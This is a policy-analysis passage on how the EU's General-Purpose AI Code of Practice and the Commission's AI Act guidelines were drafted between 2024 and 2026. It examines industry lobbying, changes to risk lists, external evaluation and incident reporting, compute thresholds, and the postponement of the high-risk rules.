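In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs. The AI Office had selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures. The other three working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, and governance. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model providers had their own workshop on 23 October.

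The chairs then worked quickly. They published the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment. The second draft followed in December, with comments due by 15 January. The third came out on 11 March 2025, about a month late, with comments due by 30 March. Participants had sent 427 submissions to an initial consultation, and they sent 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Act required a final code by 2 May, but the chairs delivered it on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the providers' duties began to apply.

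The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is unusually good evidence of influence because the chairs added short notes on what respondents had asked for and what they had changed in response. The EDPB seldom did this before 2025. The notes refer to "providers" or "other stakeholders" without naming anyone, but readers can use them to match some requests with their outcomes. The commitments in the final chapter have no such notes. The chairs therefore explained their decisions less at the end of the process than in the middle, even though companies and governments had most reason to press them at the end.

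### The charge of privileged access

At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation titled *Coded for Privileged Access*. They argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" throughout the drafting and used them to weaken the code. They relied on interviews with participants, many of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers they had obtained.

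Most of the criticism concerns access to meetings. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. It invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, and 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations had working group meetings and crowded plenary sessions. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the two groups that other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the free expression group Article 19 said the AI Office told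 them that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesperson quoted in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is wrong, because when the European Commission published the third draft, it announced dedicated workshops for model providers and national governments, but said only that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society to additional ones.

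Separate sessions are not improper in themselves, since providers know how their models work and have to carry out the commitments. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which was true of the numbers. The missing minutes are a more serious problem, because if a company told the chairs that a test was technically impossible, an academic who knew otherwise had no chance to reply. This is the dependence on firms' information that Wagner warned about, even though the process had plenty of independent experts who could have checked it.

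The campaigners also objected to Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the consultants the AI Office had hired to support the drafting. Wavestone was a Microsoft partner, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with most of the large providers, and CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and sometimes reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could still be politically problematic. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June. They had no evidence that a consultant had distorted a summary.

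At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the further accusation, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year and may well have known about this, but the article gives no source.

The evidence for unequal access is therefore strong, but it does not show whether that access changed the text. Nobody outside the provider workshops has a record of what companies asked for there. The best evidence on influence comes from the lobbying papers the companies had sent to national governments.

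### The complaint that the code went beyond the Act

Companies accused the chairs of going too far. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called the text "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in Europe. Microsoft and Google told national governments that its requirements went beyond the scope of the Act. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, technology industry bodies still thought that "serious issues remain" after the third draft, citing copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments. When the final text appeared, the trade association CCIA Europe called the burden on providers disproportionate, and Meta said the code went far beyond the Act.

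The complaint deserves consideration, since a code that helps companies comply with a law should not add to it. It had some basis on external testing. The first draft required independent experts to test models before release, but no article of the Act requires this, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing, but only as one option alongside internal testing. The complaint is weaker for the many provisions that spell out duties already in the Act. For example, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, so the chairs had to describe what an assessment involves.

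The US government took the companies' side. In late April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter that, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the campaigners, called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter. The letter can't have caused the concessions in the third draft, which was published weeks earlier, but American criticism was already public by then. Vice President JD Vance had warned at a summit in Paris in February that EU regulation could kill AI. The letter could have affected the final text, but that text was in several respects stricter than the earlier drafts, as the next three provisions show.

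### The list of systemic risks

The code's list of risks determines what companies have to test for. The first draft listed six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories "may" identify others.

In the second draft, the chairs moved automated AI research under the risk of loss of human oversight and kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the main list. They also added a second list of "additional risks for consideration", including privacy infringements and sexual abuse material. The campaigners say the weaker, optional category began with this draft. But signatories had to "commit to considering" these additional risks, slightly firmer wording than the "may" in the November draft.

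Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for discrimination to move to the optional list, and the third draft made this change. According to the campaigners, providers then had to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. No other request in the record matches its result more closely, and the shared wording suggests that the two competitors had coordinated.

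The legal explanation is also plausible. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Only a very capable model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, but much simpler software has marked down women's job applications. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributed the change to a "narrow interpretation" that requires a causal link between advanced capabilities and the risk. It objected that Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. The second draft also justified including them on the grounds that many companies build products on the same few models, so a biased model can pass its faults on to all those products.

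The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and other civil society organisations wrote to the chairs and the Commission, noting that an international scientific report on AI safety treated discrimination and privacy violations as established harms of general-purpose AI. Members of the European Parliament also protested that the drafters were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a text that legislators had agreed (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025).

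The final code requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but the chairs partly accommodated the critics by also requiring signatories to identify other systemic risks. The examples signatories "will draw upon" include non-discrimination, privacy, sexual abuse material and damage to democratic processes. A provider then keeps only the risks that meet the Act's definition. One provider could leave out discrimination against job applicants after concluding that weaker models cause it too, while another could reach the opposite conclusion.

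Google and Microsoft therefore got what they asked for, and the critics got a duty to consider the risk, which the third draft had made optional. The two companies probably contributed to the change, but their best argument was the wording of the Act, and the AI Office's lawyers, who advised the chairs, could read that for themselves. The papers also went to national governments, whose representatives met the chairs in the AI Board. A government may have repeated the companies' argument there, though no document shows that one did.

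### External evaluation

The chairs recorded the disagreement over external evaluation. Under the first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model, for instance by the AI Office or a third party. Some respondents then asked for stricter requirements, while others wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers urged caution, arguing that there were still few qualified assessors, that outside testing could turn into a system of prior approval, and that in some cases it would be unnecessary and onerous.

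In the second draft, the chairs narrowed the duty to use outside assessors. A provider needed them for a risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could use its own staff. The chairs also stressed that a provider could disagree with the assessors and release the model anyway. They linked these changes to providers' concerns, so this is the best-documented industry success in the drafting.

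The third draft reversed part of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the code's safeguards had become considerably weaker since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment. Industry bodies still called these assessments burdensome.

In the final text, providers must use independent external evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is at least similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. The second covers a provider that looked for qualified evaluators early but could not appoint any. A provider using either exception must explain why in its report to the AI Office. Under the second draft, a company could do the evaluation itself if it had enough expertise and a reassuring comparison with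 another model. Under the final text, a company releasing a model that outperforms all earlier ones can use only the second exception.

The first exception is still generous for small updates to older models, because it lets companies avoid outside testing altogether. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the safe comparison even if it never went through the code's assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This seems reasonable for a faster version of an old chatbot, but the company makes the comparison itself.

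The rules for testing after release grew stronger too. Few respondents had objected to them in the first draft. Under the final text, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its step-by-step reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks). The indicator proposed in the second draft would have allowed 60 days.

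Providers did not get their main request, for voluntary assessment, but the chairs accepted their practical point about the shortage of assessors and kept it to the end. The Act does not explain this outcome well, because the chairs could have followed it and still left external testing optional. The chairs' independence and pressure from other stakeholders, who, in the chairs' words, "strongly emphasise" mandatory testing, are a better explanation.

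### Incident reporting

Incident reporting provoked much less argument. The Act itself obliges providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so companies could not say that the chairs had added the duty. Respondents to the first draft were positive and mainly asked what counted as an incident and how to report one.

The first draft also covered near misses, in which a serious incident almost happened. The second draft only encouraged companies to report them. The chairs explained that they were correcting an inconsistency, because the first draft had mentioned near misses in a detailed measure but not in the commitment above it. They could have corrected it by adding near misses to the commitment instead, but the notes do not mention any company asking for the weaker version.

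Between the second draft and the final text, most of the requirements became stricter.

| Point | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to report | Once the company confirms its suspicion that the model was involved | When the company establishes the link or suspects it with reasonable likelihood |
| Deadline for the first report | "Without undue delay" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
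| Later reports | Add evidence where appropriate | Every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution |
| Breaches of fundamental rights | Not among the examples that companies should concentrate on finding | Report within 15 days |
| Near misses | Encouraged | Only as part of a pattern linked to a serious incident |
| Keeping records | At least 12 months | At least five years |

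If thieves copied a model's files, the second draft would have let the company decide how soon to tell the AI Office. The final text requires the company to do so within five days of learning that its model was involved.

In the third draft, the chairs dropped the code's performance indicators and instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They could also copy the deadlines in Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems and sets reporting limits of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The code uses the same figures and adds a five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines could have been adopted without any lobbying. Companies had asked for clarity, and fixed deadlines are clear, although companies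 may have wanted a different kind of clarity.

### What else companies gained, and what lasted

The second draft also made a less visible concession than the change to the list of risks, according to its notes. Under the first draft, the safety report that a company sent to the AI Office had to be the same one it used for its own decisions. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that legal departments might start vetting staff who wanted to research systemic risks. The chairs removed the requirement and asked only for the reasoning behind the decision. The objection had merit, because employees write more freely when a regulator won't read what they write. But the AI Office lost a simple safeguard against companies preparing one account for themselves and another for the regulator.

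Whistleblower protection is also no longer a separate commitment in the final text. It appears mostly in examples of a "healthy risk culture", though the EU's whistleblowing directive still applies. Companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks.

The number of commitments for providers of models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. This exaggerates the retreat, because much of the fall came from merging commitments. Companies must still report to the AI Office before release and define in advance what level of risk they would refuse to accept. Loss of control stayed on the list of systemic risks from the first draft to the last. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter went "far beyond current industry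 practices". The Ada Lovelace Institute had said that the third draft largely drew on what companies already did. Both may be right, since the chairs added a good deal between the third draft in March and the final text in July, and requiring companies to do consistently what they had done when it suited them is itself a change.

Industry may also have cared more about other chapters. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told the campaigners that companies' resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought from others with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". LexBlog noted that the final text dropped that duty too.

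The Commission's changing priorities, as well as lobbying, favoured a lighter code. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes how the Commission had turned towards competitiveness and cutting red tape since the Act was adopted, and concludes that the code faced a "challenging political situation". In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the code, promised that it would not create "any extra burden". Her promise came a week after criticism from Meta and Google, so the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of the Commission's priorities. Both explanations fit the copyright chapter better than the safety chapter, where the chairs tightened several rules after the promise.

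### Refusing to sign

Companies knew that a voluntary code with no signatories would embarrass the Commission. A civil society participant told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters would offer "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati complained that some in the EU had made signatures the measure of the code's success, which let companies dilute the code by refusing to sign.

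Meta seems to have been the first company to seek changes to the code by refusing to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati date its refusal to February 2025, five months before the final text. The campaigners report that Meta's chief lobbyist made the refusal conditional on significant changes, and that Google also cast doubt on signing. If Meta's refusal was conditional, it was a bargaining position, since an unconditional refusal would have given the chairs no reason to concede anything. The March draft softened the copyright rules and changed its classification of discrimination. Meta still declined to sign in July, while Google signed.

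The European Commission (2025) told providers that if they signed, it would focus on monitoring whether they kept to the code, which would mean more predictability and less paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission could give the code general validity through an implementing act, which would make it the official benchmark even for companies that had refused to sign. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

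Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 signatories, including those five, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI. It did not list Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, the longest and most demanding of the three. It will have to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Its choice supports the view that companies found copyright harder to accept than safety. xAI could sign a single chapter only because the chairs had written the chapters as separate documents.

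Meta's threat not to sign may have influenced the Commission's tone and the copyright chapter. Its effect is harder to find in the safety chapter, where the rules on external evaluation and incident reporting became stricter after the threat. Companies that already tested their models for dangerous capabilities could accept those rules more easily, and signing was less work for them than designing an alternative and defending it to the AI Office.

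### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority.

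These powers were four months old in early December 2026, which is little time for an investigation and a decision, let alone an appeal. The code's legal force therefore remains largely untested. It would be tested if a signatory departed from a commitment and argued that it still complied with the Act, as the code's wording allows. It would also be tested if the AI Office had to decide whether a company such as Meta, which chose its own methods, had done as much as Article 55 requires. The AI Office would find it hard to judge such a company without using the code as a benchmark, and the company would probably repeat its argument that the code goes beyond the law.

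Outsiders may see little of this. Signatories send their full reports and incident notifications to the AI Office, which must keep confidential information secret, and the public gets summaries at most. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. It could well discuss questions such as how similar a model must be to an older one to be exempt from external evaluation. The companies that have to follow the answer would take part in that discussion, as they did in the provider workshops.

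## European Commission guidelines on the AI Act, 2024–2026

The European Commission itself writes the guidelines on which companies have the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, a question the code of practice doesn't settle. It also writes guidelines on other questions, such as what counts as AI. Companies can comment on the guidelines but aren't asked to sign them, so they can't withhold their signatures as they can with the code.

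The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines' weight depends on who enforces a given rule. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Their governments comment on the guidelines through the AI Board, but an authority could still read the Act differently from the Commission.

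### What counts as AI and which uses the Act bans

The Act bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and within days the Commission published guidelines on them and on the definition of an AI system. In late 2024 it had consulted on both subjects with a questionnaire but no draft text, so outsiders can't compare a draft with the final version.

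The main public record is CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), published about three months after the guidelines. Campaigners criticised CEPS, a think tank, for its corporate members when it helped with the code of practice. A notice on the website of Malta's IDPC gives the number of replies as nearly 400. CEPS reports that 72 replies, or 18.8% of the total, came from Germany, which implies a total of about 383. The table uses that total to convert CEPS's percentages into approximate numbers.

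| Type of respondent | Share | Replies (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry associations and other industry organisations | 20.9% | 80 |
| Companies that supply AI systems | 15.1% | 58 |
| Organisations that use AI systems | 11.2% | 43 |
| Civil society organisations | 14.1% | 54 |
| Academia | 10.7% | 41 |
| Public authorities | 8.1% | 31 |
| Individual citizens | 5.7% | 22 |
| Others | 13.3% | 51 |

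CEPS adds the first three groups to get 47.2% and concludes that the consultation heavily over-represented industry and technical stakeholders. The notice on the IDPC's website describes this share as a majority. It is less than half, although some of the "others" may also be businesses.

The respondents were fairly mixed by the standards of EU consultations. Civil society alone supplied 14% of the replies, compared with about 5% from all non-business groups in the study of ten EU agencies. CEPS compares citizens' share of replies with their share of the population, which is also a harsh test because one reply can represent many people. BEUC replied once for consumers in many countries, and about 18% of all respondents said they were answering for other organisations. Belgium had 58 replies, second only to Germany, probably because so many trade associations and campaign groups have offices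 in Brussels. No replies came from Bulgaria, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania or Malta.

Many respondents worried that the definition of AI would cover ordinary software and asked the Commission to explain terms such as "autonomy" and "inference". In FEDMA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024), the European marketing industry distinguished between AI that learns and traditional systems that follow hard-coded rules. CAIDP Europe, a civil society group, also asked for a clear distinction between AI and simple software, but defined AI by its effect on people's safety or rights.

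The two approaches can give different answers for a program such as a lender's that rejects everyone who earns less than €20,000. Because the program follows a fixed rule, FEDMA's approach would exclude it, while a test based on people's rights might not. CAIDP Europe also wanted the Commission to state that the bans cover private companies and to treat "dark patterns" (designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make) as manipulation.

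The Commission has since repeated that not every software application falls under the Act. Both sides broadly wanted this, so the statement doesn't show that industry brought it about.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The guidelines on general-purpose models are better documented, because the Commission published a detailed working text before it consulted. It took comments from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and issued the final version on 18 July.

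The Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't say how developers should check whether their own models qualify. A recital says that models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, should qualify if trained on a large amount of data. The Commission wanted a test that even small developers could apply easily, so it chose the number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

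In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the European Commission proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training had taken more than 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines raise the threshold tenfold to 10^23 FLOP and apply it to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text.

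For many language models, a developer can estimate the training calculations with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. One model in the annex to the April text has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × 1.1 billion × 3 trillion, or about 2 × 10^22.

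The model's training compute was twice the April threshold and a fifth of the July one. Under the April text, the Commission would have presumed that the model was general-purpose. Unless the developer could show otherwise, it would have had to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, unless an open-source exemption applied, document the model. Under the July text, the same model normally falls outside these rules, although the Commission can still include a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable. To cross the July threshold, the developer would have had to train the model on about 15 trillion tokens, five times as many as it used.

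The Commission explained the change in a footnote. It had based the April figure on four models with roughly a billion parameters or more, three of which were trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It decided that several of its smaller examples did not represent what the Act should cover, because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. It dropped two of them, including the model described above, and added six others. Only one of the eight models on the final list was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

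This is a reasonable explanation, but the new test still produces odd results. The one model below the threshold has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the number in the recital. Another has only 600 million but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The amount of computation used in training depends on both the model's size and the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of data can exceed the threshold while a larger one does not.

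The footnote doesn't mention a request from any respondent. The Commission also showed an earlier version to national governments on 30 June and took advice from a pool of experts, so the change could have come from companies, academics, officials or the Commission's own review of its examples.

Whoever proposed it, the change mainly helped developers of small models. The largest companies gained almost nothing from it, because their leading models far exceed both thresholds. The threshold that matters to them is 10^25, above which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Legislators wrote that figure into the Act, so the Commission can't change it through guidelines.

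### When a new version is a new model

Another change matters more to the companies with the most capable models. After the initial training run, a company usually keeps improving a model with further training. In April, the Commission proposed to treat the result as a separate model if this later training used more than a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In July, it decided that any later development by or on behalf of the same company is part of the same model, however much training it involves.

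Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it, and then uses another 5 × 10^24 to make it much better at programming. Under the April text, the improved version would have counted as a new model, requiring its own documentation and systemic risk assessment. Under the July text, the company updates the existing documents and continues its existing assessment. It must still assess risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions, but there is no longer a numerical threshold at which it must start again.

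In the July text, the Commission also wrote that the extra time until August 2027 for models already on the market covers them "throughout their entire lifecycle". A company that released a model in July 2025 could therefore upgrade it substantially and still use the later deadline for the improved versions. The Commission justified its broad view of a model by noting that developers now merge, compress and retrain models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and the next begins. This is a real difficulty, but a numerical limit was one way to deal with it.

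The table shows some other changes. Several also appear in a comparison by a law firm, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

| Point | April text | July text | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of the 10^22 or 10^23 threshold | A presumption that the developer can rebut | An "indicative criterion" | Slightly easier |
| Accuracy of estimates | Approximations are valid if they change the result by less than 5% | The whole estimate should be accurate to within 30% | Easier |
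| Checking in advance whether a model will pass 10^25 | Estimate the initial training run | Estimate all the training, before the initial run starts | Stricter |
| Conditions allowed in an open-source licence | Credit for the developer and similar terms for sharing | Also reasonable limits on seriously dangerous uses | Easier |
| Arguing that safeguards remove the systemic risk | Not addressed | Not a reason to escape the stricter duties | Stricter |

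The 30% margin could matter near the 10^25 threshold. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25, and so passed the threshold without knowing it, even though it followed the Commission's advice on estimates. The stricter entries show that companies didn't get everything they wanted. The open-source change may also help safety, because it lets a developer forbid dangerous uses without losing the exemptions for open-source models.

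The Commission had expected to publish these guidelines in May or June 2025 but finished them 15 days before the duties began. The duties still began on schedule, and the Commission invited companies that expected difficulties to contact the AI Office early.

### High-risk systems

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems, as opposed to models, apply to those it classifies as high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

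- It is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device or a machine, or is itself such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity with the rules.
- It has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and assessing asylum applications.

Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records a first consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation, responded, as did the financial industry in AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*. The questionnaire asked how to interpret the high-risk rules and whether the lists of high-risk uses and bans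 needed amending, so respondents could use a consultation about guidance to ask for changes to the law.

The Commission missed its February deadline for the high-risk AI guidelines and published the draft on 19 May, 15 weeks late. A spokesperson said it had revised the timetable to take account of as much stakeholder feedback as possible (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

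The European Commission seems to have extended the consultation on the draft by a month, from 23 June to 23 July, giving respondents a little over nine weeks instead of five. A law firm's summary from May, William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), gives the earlier date. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its advice service for the Act, gives the later one, and Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported on 24 July that the consultation had closed the day before.

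### The complaint that the draft covers too much

Business groups told the Commission that the draft would put too many systems, including general-purpose AI, in the high-risk category. Two passages explain why.

The first passage concerns products, many of which manufacturers may check against EU safety rules themselves, without an outside inspector. Companies had assumed that AI in these self-checked products could not be high-risk, because the Act refers to assessment by a third party. In the draft, the Commission asks instead whether the product undergoes "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale. A manufacturer's own checks can count as such scrutiny if the manufacturer has to apply official technical standards. The law firm Osborne Clarke concluded in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that this test would make substantially more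 systems high-risk than a straightforward reading of the Act suggests.

Business has the stronger argument on the wording, because "third-party" normally means someone other than the manufacturer and the Commission's test weakens that condition considerably. The draft still excludes AI whose failure would endanger nobody. Software that times a lift's doors could count as a safety component because a fault could injure someone, but a smart thermostat that wastes energy when it fails would not.

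The other passage concerns general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Whether a system has a listed use depends on the purpose its supplier intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a supplier as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A company that sells an assistant for "every task in your office" and shows a manager using it to rank job applicants could have to meet the high-risk duties even if its terms forbid using it for recruitment.

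Here the Commission's position is easier to defend. If a disclaimer were enough, every supplier would add one, and employers would use the systems as before. But suppliers of general-purpose systems have a fair worry, because under the draft it also matters whether high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Almost any use of a capable chatbot is feasible, so much would depend on how clearly a supplier can rule uses out.

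Civil society groups had pushed in the other direction. CAIDP Europe's reply on the bans asked for them to cover more and to apply explicitly to private companies. CEPS also reported particular concern among respondents about discrimination in law enforcement, employment and financial services, all of which are on the high-risk list. For people with these concerns, the main danger is a loophole. The Act already exempts listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they only do preparatory work. The draft interprets this exemption narrowly. A supplier can't use it if the system builds profiles of people, as recruitment and credit systems usually do, and even a supplier that qualifies must document its reasoning and register the system.

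It's too early to measure who succeeded, because the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final text by early December 2026. In late November it was still collecting comments on a related template, which some users of high-risk systems will need to assess how those systems affect people's rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That consultation runs until 15 January 2027.

### How missing guidance helped to postpone the law

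By the time the draft appeared, EU legislators had already agreed to postpone the rules it explained. The Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Legislators handled these separately from the GDPR changes and finished them much sooner. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

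| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with a listed use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

More than 110 businesses based in the EU had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and technical standards were missing and the time left to prepare was shrinking. The amendment delayed the rules by two thirds of that time for listed uses and by half for products. It also tightened the Act by adding a ninth ban, which covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

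Standards had been late for longer than the guidelines. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, a benefit that guidelines can't provide. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in progress.

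The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, more than two months before the guidelines were due, so their lateness can't have been the original reason. Late standards could have been a reason from the start, and the amendment lists them as one. The European Parliament's note also mentions problems in setting up national supervision. But once the Commission had missed its own deadline for the guidelines as well, the case for postponement became harder to oppose. Duball writes that this delay played a key role in how quickly the amendment passed.

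The Commission had its own interest in the amendment, which it had proposed. On 26 January 2026, a week before the guidelines were due, Renate Nikolay, one of its senior officials, told members of the European Parliament that the amendment would give it "a bit more time" to work on guidelines, specifications or standards. The Commission said the guidelines were late because it wanted to consider more feedback, so consulting companies for longer also helped the argument for postponing the companies' duties.

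There is no evidence that any company deliberately slowed the guidelines or the standards, but companies have some influence over how quickly European standards appear because their experts help write them. As with card payments, the prospect of an extension may also have led some firms to put off preparing.

### Can firms comply with duties that nobody has explained?

The case for waiting is strongest for companies that couldn't tell whether the rules covered them. A manufacturer that checks its own products might have believed until May 2026 that its AI was not high-risk. A supplier unsure of its listed system's status would have had only 75 days between the draft and the original start date. If it guessed wrong, it could have faced a fine or spent heavily on duties it didn't have. Companies that built compliance systems before the standards existed might also have had to rebuild them.

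But many companies could tell without guidelines that the Act covered them. The Act has listed recruitment as a high-risk use since legislators published it in July 2024, so a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could have started testing its data and keeping records. The guidelines don't bind anyone, so the duties would have existed without them. The Commission could have published examples of the obvious cases much earlier than its answers to the difficult ones.

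Elsewhere in the Act, the first eight bans took effect before their guidelines appeared, and the duties for general-purpose AI models began two weeks after theirs. The Commission could not enforce the general-purpose duties for the first year, but it stressed that they still applied. Legislators could have done the same with the duties for high-risk systems, but they postponed those duties instead. As a result, someone rejected by recruitment software in early 2027 can't rely on the Act's rules on data quality or human oversight, even if the software is clearly on the high-risk list.

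A compromise would have been to start on time for the obvious cases and postpone the rest. That would have been fairer to the people affected, but it would have required a reliable way to separate obvious cases from doubtful ones, which the missing guidelines were meant to provide.

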